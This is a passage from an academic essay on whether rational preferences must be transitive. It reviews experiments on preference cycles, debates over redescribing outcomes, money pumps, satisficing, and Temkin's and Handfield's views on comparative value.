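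Six of the eight violated this condition, five of them by a statistically significant amount on Tversky's test. Participant 6 is a clear example. This student picked G₁ over G₂ every time, G₂ over G₃ 80% of the time, G₃ over G₄ 90% of the time and G₄ over G₅ 75% of the time, but picked G₅ over G₁ 80% of the time. Because of the screening, we can't infer from the experiment how common such cycles are, and Tversky didn't claim that we could.

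He treated two gambles as the same if they had the same prize and the same odds. To redescribe the results, we would have to claim that G₁ is one outcome when the alternative is G₂ and another when it is G₅, perhaps because a player would feel foolish after passing up much better odds. Some people might feel that way, but one participant said that he took the higher payoff when choosing between neighbouring gambles because they differed little, and the higher probability when choosing between G₁ and G₅ because they differed a lot. This explanation, like the academic's reasons, concerns how the options compare and doesn't justify distinguishing two versions of G₁.

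When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it. If they had cared about what they turned down, we might expect some of them to have objected that G₁ wasn't the same gamble each time. It seems more likely that they thought of G₁ as one gamble and hadn't noticed the cycle.

### Cycles from regret

Redescription is more natural when the cycle comes from regret. In regret theory, people compare two gambles by what each would pay in the same circumstances, and a large missed gain hurts more than several small ones that add up to it. Suppose someone draws one of three balls, each equally likely, and chooses between two of these gambles:

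| Gamble | Ball 1 | Ball 2 | Ball 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| Y | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| Z | $30 | $10 | $20 |

Suppose also that missing out on $10 costs her $2.50 in regret, and missing out on $20 costs her $10. If she picks X over Y, she misses $10 on two of the balls, at an average cost of $1.67. If she picks Y over X, she misses $20 on one ball, at an average cost of $3.33. So she picks X. For the same reason she picks Y over Z and Z over X, although all three gambles offer the same prizes with the same chances.

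In 1991 Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden published an experiment on cycles that regret theory predicts. People's choices cycled in the predicted direction more often than in the opposite direction. If the cycles were just careless mistakes, one might expect both directions to be equally common.

But mistakes can favour one direction. Suppose that everyone ranks three gambles X ≻ Y ≻ Z and picks the wrong one from each pair a quarter of the time. To display the cycle X ≻ Y ≻ Z ≻ X, a person has to make only one mistake, which happens with a probability of 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 14%. The opposite cycle takes two mistakes and has a probability of about 5%. One direction is then three times as common as the other, although nobody has cyclic preferences. (This explanation is less convincing for the gambles in the table, because someone who cares only about prizes and chances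 has no reason to rank them.)

Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti replicated the experiments in 1993. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, report that Sopher and Gigliotti could explain the choices with transitive preferences and random errors. However, some of the error rates they needed were above 25%, which is high for choices between two simple gambles.

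Even if the cycles are real, whether they violate transitivity depends on how the outcomes are described. The person in the example has cyclic preferences if the outcomes are sums of money, but transitive preferences if they are things like "$10 when I could have had $30". On the second description, gamble X is worth $18.33 to her when the alternative is Y and $16.67 when it is Z. This description has a basis in the theory, which predicted the cycle from regret.

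### People who change their minds

Variation in people's preferences could also explain apparent cycles. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a dissertation adviser who lets her student propose two places to meet. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each in 20 cases out of 30. These choices violate weak stochastic transitivity. But her ranking is transitive on each day, because she always picks the place nearer to where she is teaching, and she teaches in different buildings on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays.

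This explanation doesn't fit everything. Let P(x, y) be the probability that someone picks x over y. If her ranking is transitive on every occasion, she ranks x above z whenever she ranks x above y and y above z. The probability that she does both is at least P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1, so P(x, z) must be at least that large too. Rearranging gives the *triangle inequality*:

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

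For Jim's adviser, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so she just satisfies the inequality. His friend Bob's adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop only 70% of the time. For her, the left side is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so no mixture of transitive rankings could produce her choices.

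Regenwetter and his co-authors applied this kind of test to 107 data sets from groups of people, including data from Loomes, Starmer and Sugden. In 12 of them the proportions didn't fit any mixture of strict rankings, but the misfit was statistically significant in only four, about the number expected by chance. They also point out that when Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 with a more suitable test, only one of his violations of weak stochastic transitivity remained significant. A later reanalysis by Myung and colleagues supported Tversky's conclusion, but it didn't consider mixtures of rankings.

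This is a good reason to distrust many reported cycles, but it doesn't show that people's preferences are transitive. Suppose half of a group has the cycle X ≻ Y ≻ Z ≻ X and the other half has the opposite cycle. Each gamble then wins half the choices in every pair, so the group easily satisfies the triangle inequality, although nobody in it has transitive preferences. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) point out that some random ways of choosing rarely lead to cycles, so a low number of cycles doesn't prove that an individual has fixed transitive preferences and occasionally makes a mistake.

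The adviser's case resembles redescription, since we could call the coffee shop on Monday and the coffee shop on Friday different outcomes. But the model can still rule out some patterns of choice, because her ranking depends on the day and not on which places Jim proposes. For the same reason, the model can't account for Maurice's choices. If he always picks home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home, the left side of the inequality is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, which violates it. He has to split an outcome, because changing his mind wouldn't produce those choices.

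There is some recent evidence of cycles that pass the stricter test. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments that found violations using Regenwetter's method. People complied with transitivity much more often when the display made it easier to judge each option as a whole. This makes the cycles harder to explain by redescribing the outcomes, because a new display doesn't change what people get or what they turn down. If the cycles came from caring about the rejected option, one would expect them to persist.

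It fits better with the idea that people compare options one attribute at a time. *Violations of transitive preference* (2024) compares two theories of this kind. In one, people ignore small differences in an attribute, as Tversky thought his participants did. In the other, they weigh the difference in one attribute against the difference in another. Neither theory needs to treat the same gamble as two outcomes.

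### What response times can add

Choice frequencies may not be enough to show that an agent's preferences violate transitivity. Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023), in *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, prove that a large class of models with nontransitive preferences yields the same choice frequencies as models with transitive ones. In the transitive models, each option has a fixed value, but the agent also cares how she spreads her choices over the options, so she may prefer to randomise. The proof treats each menu separately, which seems to let her taste for randomising vary with the menu. That would have much the same effect as including the menu in the description of the outcome.

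Fosgerau and Rehbeck also show that the hypothesis critics of transitivity propose, that an agent has nontransitive preferences, can itself be empty. If nothing restricts those preferences, we can say that whatever choice frequencies we observe on a menu measure how strongly the agent prefers each option on that menu. The hypothesis then fits any behaviour, just as transitivity does when we can redescribe outcomes freely.

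Some researchers conclude that we need other data, such as how long people take to decide. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to separate preferences from mistakes. When two options seem almost equally good, people choose more slowly and make more mistakes, so mistakes tend to be slow. If someone picks x more often than y, however short a time limit we set, they infer that she prefers x. The paper proves that any model of noisy choice that has these features and fits the frequencies and response times must also rank x above y.

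The paper applies the test to two earlier experiments. In one, 60 people each made 960 choices. In the other, 30 people each made 200 choices among five lotteries, ranging from a 29% chance of $500 to a 41% chance of $400. These were experimental dollars, each worth one euro cent. The researchers looked at sequences of lotteries that began and ended with the same lottery, and kept those for which the test settled every preference. On average, a person's preferences violated transitivity in 19% of these sequences in the first experiment and 14% in the second.

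One participant picked a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 in 90% of trials. But the same participant picked the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 in 60% of trials. The test confirmed all three preferences, so they form a cycle.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani call their evidence conclusive, which seems too strong. Their proof assumes that we know a person's true choice frequencies and response times, but this participant faced each pair only about 20 times. Even if she had no preference between the $450 and $400 lotteries, there would be about a one-in-four chance that she picked the $450 one at least 12 times out of 20. The response times help, but they come from the same few trials.

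Even perfect data of this kind would rule out only mistakes and changes of mind. We could still redescribe the outcomes to include the lottery the participant rejected. To count her preferences as a violation, we therefore have to assume that a 41% chance of $400 is the same outcome for her whichever lottery she turned down. This is plausible, because the most common cycles in the data look like the academic's. People repeatedly accept a slightly smaller prize for slightly better odds, and then accept much worse odds to get the large prize back.

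### Sen on consistency

According to Sen, every test needs an assumption of this kind. In his 1993 paper he argues that choices can't be inconsistent on their own. Two statements contradict each other if one denies what the other asserts, but picking x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z} are not statements. They would conflict if the first choice meant that x is better than y and the second that y is better than x. Whether they mean this depends on what the person is trying to do. If x, y and z are pieces of cake and she wants the largest piece that manners allow, her choices don't mean this.

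Conversely, someone who wants to be rich but always takes the smallest sum on offer satisfies the contraction property.

Sen's argument is convincing, and it means we have to find out what people are aiming at before we can say that their choices conflict. But we can still detect violations. If we knew the guest cared only about the size of her piece, we could say that her two choices conflict.

### Preferences as choices or as states of mind

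What counts as evidence of a transitivity violation depends on what a preference is. On the *behavioural* reading, which is popular among economists, to prefer x to y is just to choose x over y, or to be disposed to. On the *mentalistic* reading, a preference is a state of mind that helps to explain the choice. Thoma defends the behavioural reading partly because it applies more widely. People choose out of habit, impulse or a sense of obligation, and economists can describe all these choices without knowing what caused them. They can even apply the theory to rats and pigeons.

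On the behavioural reading, showing a violation is either too easy or impossible. If the outcomes are home, Rome and mountaineering, Maurice's choices are cyclic preferences, whatever he tells us about cowardice. If each outcome includes the menu it was chosen from, no choices could ever be cyclic. We can't tell from his choices alone which set of outcomes to use.

Thoma avoids part of this problem by requiring economists to describe options in a way that fits what the agent believes about them. Otherwise, someone who changed her choice after learning something new would look inconsistent. With this requirement, the diner who switches from fish to steak when he hears about the frog's legs no longer looks inconsistent. The requirement helps less with Maurice, who believes throughout that staying at home is cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering. We still need to know whether he cares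 about being cowardly.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2016) defend the mentalistic reading. They compare preferences to electrons, which scientists accept because electrons help explain observations. Thoma describes their view as functionalist, meaning that a preference counts as a state of mind because it plays the role of a desire in explaining what people do. Functionalists don't have to treat preferences as hidden feelings behind the choices. Buchak notes that a functionalist can hold both that utility is psychologically real and that its connection to preferences is part of what makes it utility.

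On this reading, Maurice's choices, his explanations, his hesitations and his relief when someone cancels the trip are all evidence about his preferences. His choices alone never prove that he has violated transitivity, but all the evidence together can make it likely. This reading seems better for judging whether someone is rational. It also makes more sense of the attempt to separate preferences from mistakes, since a mistake in this sense is a choice that goes against the person's preference.

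Thoma doubts that people have preferences between such finely described outcomes, but this is less of a problem if they can work out those preferences from coarser attitudes, as Maurice can.

### One ranking for every menu

Roughly, in Dietrich and List's model of *reason-based choice*, each option has properties, some of which may depend on what else is on the menu. Only some of an option's properties motivate the agent. She ranks bundles of motivating properties and picks the option with the highest-ranked bundle. The same ranking has to cover every context, so an option with the same motivating properties on two menus has the same place in her ranking both times.

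As in Pettit's account, the properties the agent cares about determine which differences matter. The model adds a clear way to use choices from some menus to test choices from others. If only standing and salary motivate the academic, her full (A), associate (B) and assistant (C) professorships have the same motivating properties on every menu, so no ranking can fit her cyclic choices.

Suppose someone defends her by suggesting that she also cares whether a job is the best paid on offer. A is never the best paid, C always is, and B is only when C isn't available. Let B₊ be the associate professorship when it is the best paid job on offer, and B₋ the same job when it isn't.

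| Menu | Outcomes | She picks |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | A, B₊ | A |
| {B, C} | B₋, C | B₋ |
| {A, C} | A, C | C |

These choices fit the ranking

B₋ ≻ C ≻ A ≻ B₊

and there is no cycle. But the same ranking now commits her to picking B from the menu of all three jobs. If she picks A or C instead, no ranking of these properties fits her choices. Of the 24 possible patterns of choice among the three jobs, ten fit some strict ranking when we include the new property, compared with six when only standing and salary count.

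We can test the suggestion by adding a fourth job, D, which pays $7,000 at a college where she would never work. On the menu {A, B, D}, the associate professorship is no longer the best paid job, so she should prefer it to the full professorship. But she told us that she prefers A to B because the extra standing matters more to her than $500, and an unwelcome offer doesn't change that. If she picks A, the redescription has failed. We don't need to decide whether it would have been rational to care about having the best paid job, because her choices show that this wasn't her reason.

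This test works because "best paid on the menu" applies to menus we haven't seen yet. If the property had been "chosen when A and B were the only options", it would have had no implications for {A, B, D}. Dietrich and List also allow the context to affect which properties motivate someone. That is realistic, but if we could use such effects without restriction to explain any awkward choice, we would again have no test.

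### Reasons, new menus and payments

People's stated reasons are one kind of evidence. It is best to ask for them before pointing out the cycle, because afterwards people may look for a reason that makes them seem consistent. Even sincere explanations can be wrong, so we should check whether they fit the choices. Tversky did this with the participant who said he ignored small differences in probability, and found that the explanation described his choices well.

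Choices from new menus are stronger evidence. We can use some of a person's choices to find a redescription and the rest to test it. For example, Jim could use his adviser's first 90 choices to work out that she goes to whichever place is nearest. He could then predict from her timetable that next Monday she will pick the alumni centre over the coffee shop, although she usually picks the coffee shop. If predictions like this kept succeeding, it would be unreasonable to insist that her preferences are cyclic.

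If a redescription fails, its defender can always propose another, so the evidence never proves a violation. But each new proposal can be tested against new choices. If the proposals keep failing, and the coarse description together with the person's stated reasons keeps predicting what she does, the best explanation is that her preferences really are cyclic. We usually treat other hypotheses the same way when they survive only because someone keeps amending them.

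Evidence could also come from what people would pay to change the menu. Maurice picks mountaineering over staying at home. If someone else cancelled the mountaineering trip, he should be pleased, because he could then stay at home without being a coward, and he prefers that to mountaineering. He might therefore pay to have the trip cancelled. The academic picks the assistant professorship over the full one. If someone else withdrew the assistant professorship, she should be disappointed, because she would lose the job she prefers and wouldn't value the full professorship any more than before. She would therefore never pay to have it withdrawn.

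This gives us a way to test the non-practical preference for H_R over M. If Maurice thinks that paying to avoid the mountains is itself cowardly, we could ask whether he secretly hopes for bad weather.

The test can also measure regret in money. In the three-ball example, X is worth $20 to the agent if it is the only gamble available, but $18.33 if she has to turn down Y. So she should be willing to pay up to $1.67 to have Y taken off the menu before she chooses, as long as she wouldn't then regret having missed Y anyway. If she would pay nothing, regret probably isn't the reason for her cycle.

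But people may want a smaller menu for other reasons. Someone on a diet might pay a restaurant to keep cake off the menu because she is afraid she would order it, even if she doesn't think a salad is any better when there is no cake to turn down. To tell her apart from Maurice, we would have to ask why she paid, or see whether she still minds cake being on the menu after the kitchen has closed.

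## Keeping coarse outcomes and giving up transitivity

Suppose the academic's choices, her stated reasons and her refusal to pay for a smaller menu all show that her preferences are cyclic. She is irrational only if rationality requires transitivity, and some economists and philosophers deny that it always does. If they are right, Maurice can be rational even if staying at home is a single outcome, so we don't need to split it in two or set a limit on such splits.

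Anand (1993), in *The Philosophy of Intransitive Preference*, denies that rationality requires transitive preferences, mostly by examining the logic of the arguments for the axiom. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, credits him with showing that redescription can turn transitive preferences into intransitive ones. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and apples to cherries. Let X be "apples instead of bananas, or cherries instead of apples", let Y be bananas, and let Z be "cherries instead of bananas, or apples instead of cherries". She then prefers X to Y (apples over bananas), Y to Z (bananas over cherries) and Z to X (apples over cherries). These descriptions are absurd, but a theorist who allows any description that removes a cycle needs a reason to forbid those that create one.

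### How good reasons can form a cycle

Maurice's preferences form a cycle because cowardice reverses one comparison, between home and mountaineering, in an otherwise ordinary ranking. Any ranking of three options becomes a cycle if a further consideration reverses only the comparison between the first and the last. Filipović concludes that cycles like Maurice's are a structural problem for transitivity, not an isolated counterexample.

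Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, list situations in which even a reflective person's choices may cycle. One kind involves an ethical rule for choosing on behalf of a group. Under majority voting, the familiar example, three voters with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB will as a group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. Another kind involves options with several attributes, such as the academic's jobs. *Context dependent choice nonlinear and nontransitive* (1988) argues that intelligent people have good reasons for cyclic preferences in too many settings for a normative theory to exclude them.

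One can object that Maurice applies different standards to different pairs, so it is no surprise that his preferences don't fit together. Baumann's main example avoids this objection because the same two considerations, taste and price, count in every comparison. Fred is choosing between a slice of pizza for $2, a plate of spaghetti for $4 and a saltimbocca (a veal dish) for $6. He hardly notices a difference of $2, but he does notice a difference of $4. Baumann gives these invented numbers for how much each difference matters to him:

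| Comparison | Taste | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti instead of pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca instead of spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Pizza instead of saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Fred prefers the first dish in each row to the second, so his preferences form a cycle. The differences in taste add up, since 0.3 and 0.3 make 0.6, but the values he places on the differences in money don't. If they did, saving $4 would be worth only 0.002 to him, and the three totals would sum to zero. They couldn't all be positive, so there would be no cycle.

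Baumann therefore still requires transitive preferences from people who care about only one thing, and from people whose considerations all add up in this way. If Kurt cares only about taste and prefers bananas to apples, apples to peaches and peaches to bananas, he is irrational. Baumann also rules out cycles that mix good options with bad or neutral ones, because nobody should prefer something bad to something good.

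This adds to Maurice's case a limit on where the axiom applies, and a cycle that doesn't depend on a consideration that matters in only one comparison. But it isn't obvious that Fred is blameless. He treats $4 as almost nothing when he spends it in two steps and as a lot when he spends it in one, and a friend could reasonably ask him to decide how much $4 matters to him. Baumann would answer that a lunch is desirable only in comparison with something else, so Fred has no underlying scale to be consistent with. This seems to be the main point of disagreement. Someone who thinks Fred can judge how much he would like each lunch before comparing them will expect his preferences to follow those judgments.

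Baumann also considers redescribing Fred's preferences as preferences between *differences*. Fred would then prefer getting spaghetti instead of pizza to spending $2 instead of $4, and so on. No difference appears in two of these preferences, so there is no cycle. But then even someone with ordinary preferences among the lunches would not have transitive preferences in any interesting sense. Baumann concludes that we must choose between coarse descriptions, under which transitivity is sometimes not required, and fine ones, under which it is trivial. But Baumann overlooks the cases in between, such as Maurice's single split, after which transitivity still requires him to choose Rome from the menu of three.

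### Choosing without a utility for each option

Anyone who accepts Fred's preferences has to give up the utility function, but can still model the preferences mathematically. *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory* (Fishburn 1991) surveys such models. One approach assigns a number to each *pair* of outcomes, as Baumann does for Fred. *Nontransitive measurable utility for decision under uncertainty* (1989) extends this to choices whose outcomes depend on chance. Each state of the world gives a pair of consequences, one for each act, and the agent compares the two acts by averaging the numbers for these pairs across states. The paper derives this rule from Savage's axioms by weakening the one that requires a transitive ranking and adding a dominance principle, roughly that the agent should prefer an act that does better in every state.

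Dominance causes trouble when preferences are cyclic. In an example that Baumann gives, with a reference to Fishburn, someone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and three circumstances are equally likely:

| Act | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First act | a | b | c |
| Second act | b | c | a |

An agent with intransitive preferences can face two acts that offer the same outcomes with the same chances, yet prefer what the first act gives her in every circumstance. Dominance then implies that the first act is better. Baumann finds this implausible and expects that we can modify dominance. So giving up transitivity probably means revising other principles too.

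The agent also needs a rule for menus of three or more options, since Fred always prefers some other lunch to the one he is considering. Baumann's answer is that Fred should just pick one, because he should eat something but rationality doesn't determine what. This is sensible for lunch, but the academic needs a more careful rule. If A⁻, the full professorship minus $20, is also on her menu, it belongs to a cycle too (A⁻ ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A⁻), but she must not be free to pick it when she could have A for nothing. The rule Thoma considers as a way to escape the pump would exclude A⁻.

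Fred could also let chance decide. *Context dependent choice nonlinear and nontransitive* adds randomised options to the menu, like the mixed strategies of game theory. Suppose Fred compares a gamble with a lunch by averaging the totals in the table above. A gamble that gives him pizza with a probability of about 37.5%, saltimbocca with the same probability and spaghetti with a probability of 25% is then as good for him as each of the three lunches. He therefore prefers nothing on the menu to this gamble. But once the gamble has given him a particular lunch, he will again prefer another.

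### Transitivity for some domains only

Filipović would individuate outcomes as goods that people can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of what else is on offer. On this view, Maurice's evening at home is the same outcome whatever he turned down, and cowardice is part of his reasoning. Filipović can still treat a stolen $100 and a gift of $100 as different outcomes, because that difference doesn't depend on the alternatives.

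Keeping outcomes coarse is attractive because preferences are then about things people can actually choose between, and nobody has to examine non-practical preferences such as Maurice's preference for H_R over M. But it means transitivity can't be a universal requirement. Filipović proposes that people may rationally have cyclic preferences when they rank options by two or more characteristics and different characteristics matter in different pairings.

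If feelings that depend on the pairing are enough to exempt an agent from transitivity, though, the axiom is in danger of becoming empty again. Herb, the investor, also has such feelings, and if he is exempt, anyone with cyclic preferences can claim the same exemption, just as anyone could claim a finer description. Baumann's boundary is clearer, but it too depends on what the agent cares about. It also exempts the academic, who would be irrational under the limits set by an agent's own attitudes.

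Filipović looks for a firmer boundary in the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's theory of *ecological rationality*. On this theory, a decision rule is rational in a given environment if it performs better there than the alternatives, by standards such as accuracy, frugality and efficiency. Veit, in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, similarly reports that work in the cognitive sciences and biology has shown that violating transitivity can be rational.

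This could help with Herb, if a high return is his only objective. He will probably earn less by following his hatreds than by buying the share with the best prospects, so we can criticise his rule without deciding whether Fiat is one outcome or two. It is less clear what would count as good performance for Maurice. Which share pays more is a matter of fact, but there may be no correct way to spend a free weekend apart from what Maurice wants. Filipović admits that the standards of performance need more work, and offers his proposal only as a draft.

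His example of such a rule is Gigerenzer's "take-the-best" heuristic, which he describes as looking through the alternatives and choosing the first acceptable one. That sounds more like satisficing. Take-the-best usually means comparing options on the most important cue first, and moving to the next cue only if they tie. If each option has a fixed value on every cue, this rule produces a transitive ranking. It can produce cycles only if it is modified, for example to ignore small differences, as Tversky thought his participants did.

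### Does satisficing avoid the money pump?

Herbert Simon proposed that people often *satisfice*, that is, take the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Filipović argues that money pumps work only on people who always try to get what they most prefer. If Herb finds all three shares acceptable, he can buy the first one he is offered and refuse to swap it.

Herb's money is then safe, but only because he doesn't act on his preferences. Someone who accepts anything above a fixed standard chooses like a person who is indifferent among all the acceptable options, and that indifference is transitive. Herb would buy the same share if his cycle ran the other way, or if he had no cycle. So a person with cyclic preferences can protect his money by satisficing, but this doesn't show that the preferences are rational.

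Satisficing can also cost the academic money. If she finds both A⁻ and A acceptable and the dean mentions A⁻ first, she will take it and pay $20 for nothing. She could avoid this by treating the job she already has as the first acceptable option, but then she would also refuse a free pay rise. Satisficing makes most sense when looking for further options takes a lot of time, effort or money, but she already knows all of her options.

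Filipović also cites a review of more than 100 studies by Hal Arkes, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig, which found no evidence that people who violated the axioms had fallen victim to money pumps. This gives the academic good reason not to worry about the dean. But the finding doesn't answer Gustafsson, who uses the pump to show a fault in her preferences rather than to predict her losses.

Baumann also replies to the pump that a rational person would refuse to go on once she saw what was happening. But the academic in the upfront pump sees everything from the start and still pays. Baumann's more plausible reply is that if cyclic preferences are acceptable for independent reasons, being open to exploitation is at worst a blameless misfortune. The case for cycles then has to rest entirely on examples like Fred.

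### Cycles that never frustrate the agent

Ahmed, in *Rational choice*, offers a test that some cyclic preferences pass. He wants a theory of rationality that gives irrational people a reason to change that they can appreciate themselves. For any decision tree T, let T* be the set of outcomes it could lead to. Let C(T*) be the outcomes that the agent would be willing to take in a single choice from all of T*, and let C*(T) be the outcomes that her choices might lead to if she goes through the tree. Her choices are rational, in Ahmed's sense, if and only if

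C*(T) ⊆ C(T*) for every tree T

Ahmed calls an agent's choices *stable* if she never ends up with something she would have rejected at the start. Hammond's rule is stricter, since it requires the outcomes she could end up with to be exactly those she would have accepted at the start. If her choices are not stable, we can show her a decision tree in which they keep her from getting what she wants. Otherwise she can dismiss our criticism, because whatever she gets will be acceptable to her.

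Whether the academic passes depends on which jobs she would take from the full menu of three. Suppose she would take only the full professorship (A), but must first choose between two shortlists, {A, C} and {B, C}, and then choose a job from that shortlist. She would take C from the first and B from the second, so she can't get A. The same problem arises if she would take only B or only C. But if she would take either A or B from the full menu, she passes, because she would always take one of them from at least one shortlist. In general, someone with her cycle passes if and only if she would take at least two of the three jobs from the full menu. Fred passes too, if he is happy to pick any of the three lunches.

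Such an agent can also avoid the upfront money pump without redescribing anything. Suppose the academic would take A, B or C, but not A⁻, from a menu of all four. To be stable, she must refuse to pay the dean at the first offer, and she then ends up with B or C. Backward induction led to the opposite choice, because she could foresee getting B and she prefers A⁻ to B. Ahmed replies that she should ask which outcomes are acceptable given everything she could still get, rather than compare A⁻ and B as if they were the only outcomes.

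Gustafsson could object that A is irrelevant if the agent knows she won't end up with it, and that she is acting against her own preference. But for Ahmed, preferring A⁻ to B only means being disposed to take A⁻ when B is the only alternative, and B is not the only alternative here. The objection is stronger if a preference is instead a judgment about which of two outcomes is better.

Ahmed's test doesn't require transitivity, but he shows that it does require something like Savage's sure-thing principle when extended to choices under uncertainty. Maurice also fails the test. He would choose only Rome from the menu of three, but if he first had to choose between {H, R} and {H, M}, he would end up at home or in the mountains. His choices are therefore unstable if outcomes are coarse, and the natural defence is that staying at home is a different outcome in each case. So the test allows some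 cycles without redescribing the outcomes, but not Maurice's, which is the one that made redescription popular.

### When value depends on the alternatives

A parallel dispute concerns which outcomes are *better*, not which ones people prefer. In *Rethinking the Good*, Larry Temkin argues that value may be "essentially comparative", meaning that how good an outcome is, or how it compares with another, may not depend only on its own features. He thinks this is a reason to deny that "better than" is transitive, whereas Broome considers its transitivity a truth of logic.

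One of Temkin's examples compares three populations. In A, everyone has a very good life. A+ adds some people whose lives are worth living but much less good. B contains the same people as A+, all equally well off. Total well-being is higher in B than in A+, but each person in B is worse off than the people in A. Temkin suggests that A is better than B, B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A.

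In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield replies that comparative value and intransitivity are separate matters. A relation can violate transitivity even if it depends only on the features of the things compared. Suppose that one person outranks another if she is at least two inches taller, or, when their heights differ by less than that, if she is heavier. Someone 70 inches tall who weighs 180 pounds outranks someone 71 inches tall who weighs 170, who outranks someone 72 inches tall who weighs 160. But the third person outranks the first, because she is two inches taller.

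"Better than" can depend on the alternatives without violating transitivity. Handfield suggests that we always ask which outcome is better *given a set of available options*. Transitivity then applies only to comparisons that assume the same set. Temkin's three judgments each assume a different pair of available options, so they don't conflict. Temkin objects that we could no longer infer what is better in one situation from what is better in another. Handfield thinks this matters less than a guarantee that every situation has at least one option that isn't worse than any other.

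Handfield's proposal would also work for Maurice, since each of his three preferences belongs to a different menu. But it has the same weakness as putting the menu into the outcome. Handfield's version of transitivity constrains how we rank the options on a single menu, but by itself it doesn't rule out any pattern of choice across menus.

Handfield also argues that if value is comparative, we probably have to accept either intransitivity or some outcomes that we can't rank against each other, and that the second is less of a problem. Many philosophers already accept unranked outcomes. Someone with such gaps in her preferences needs only an extra rule for unranked options, such as keeping what she has, to avoid exploitation. He thinks someone with cyclic preferences will almost certainly have to choose against her preferences at some point.

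The academic, however, would have to stop ranking two of the three pairs of jobs. Under transitivity, any two of her preferences require the opposite of the third, so leaving only one pair unranked would still violate it. She could keep just one preference, say for the assistant professorship over the full one. This would protect her from the dean, but anyone who finds all three of her preferences reasonable will think she has given up too much.
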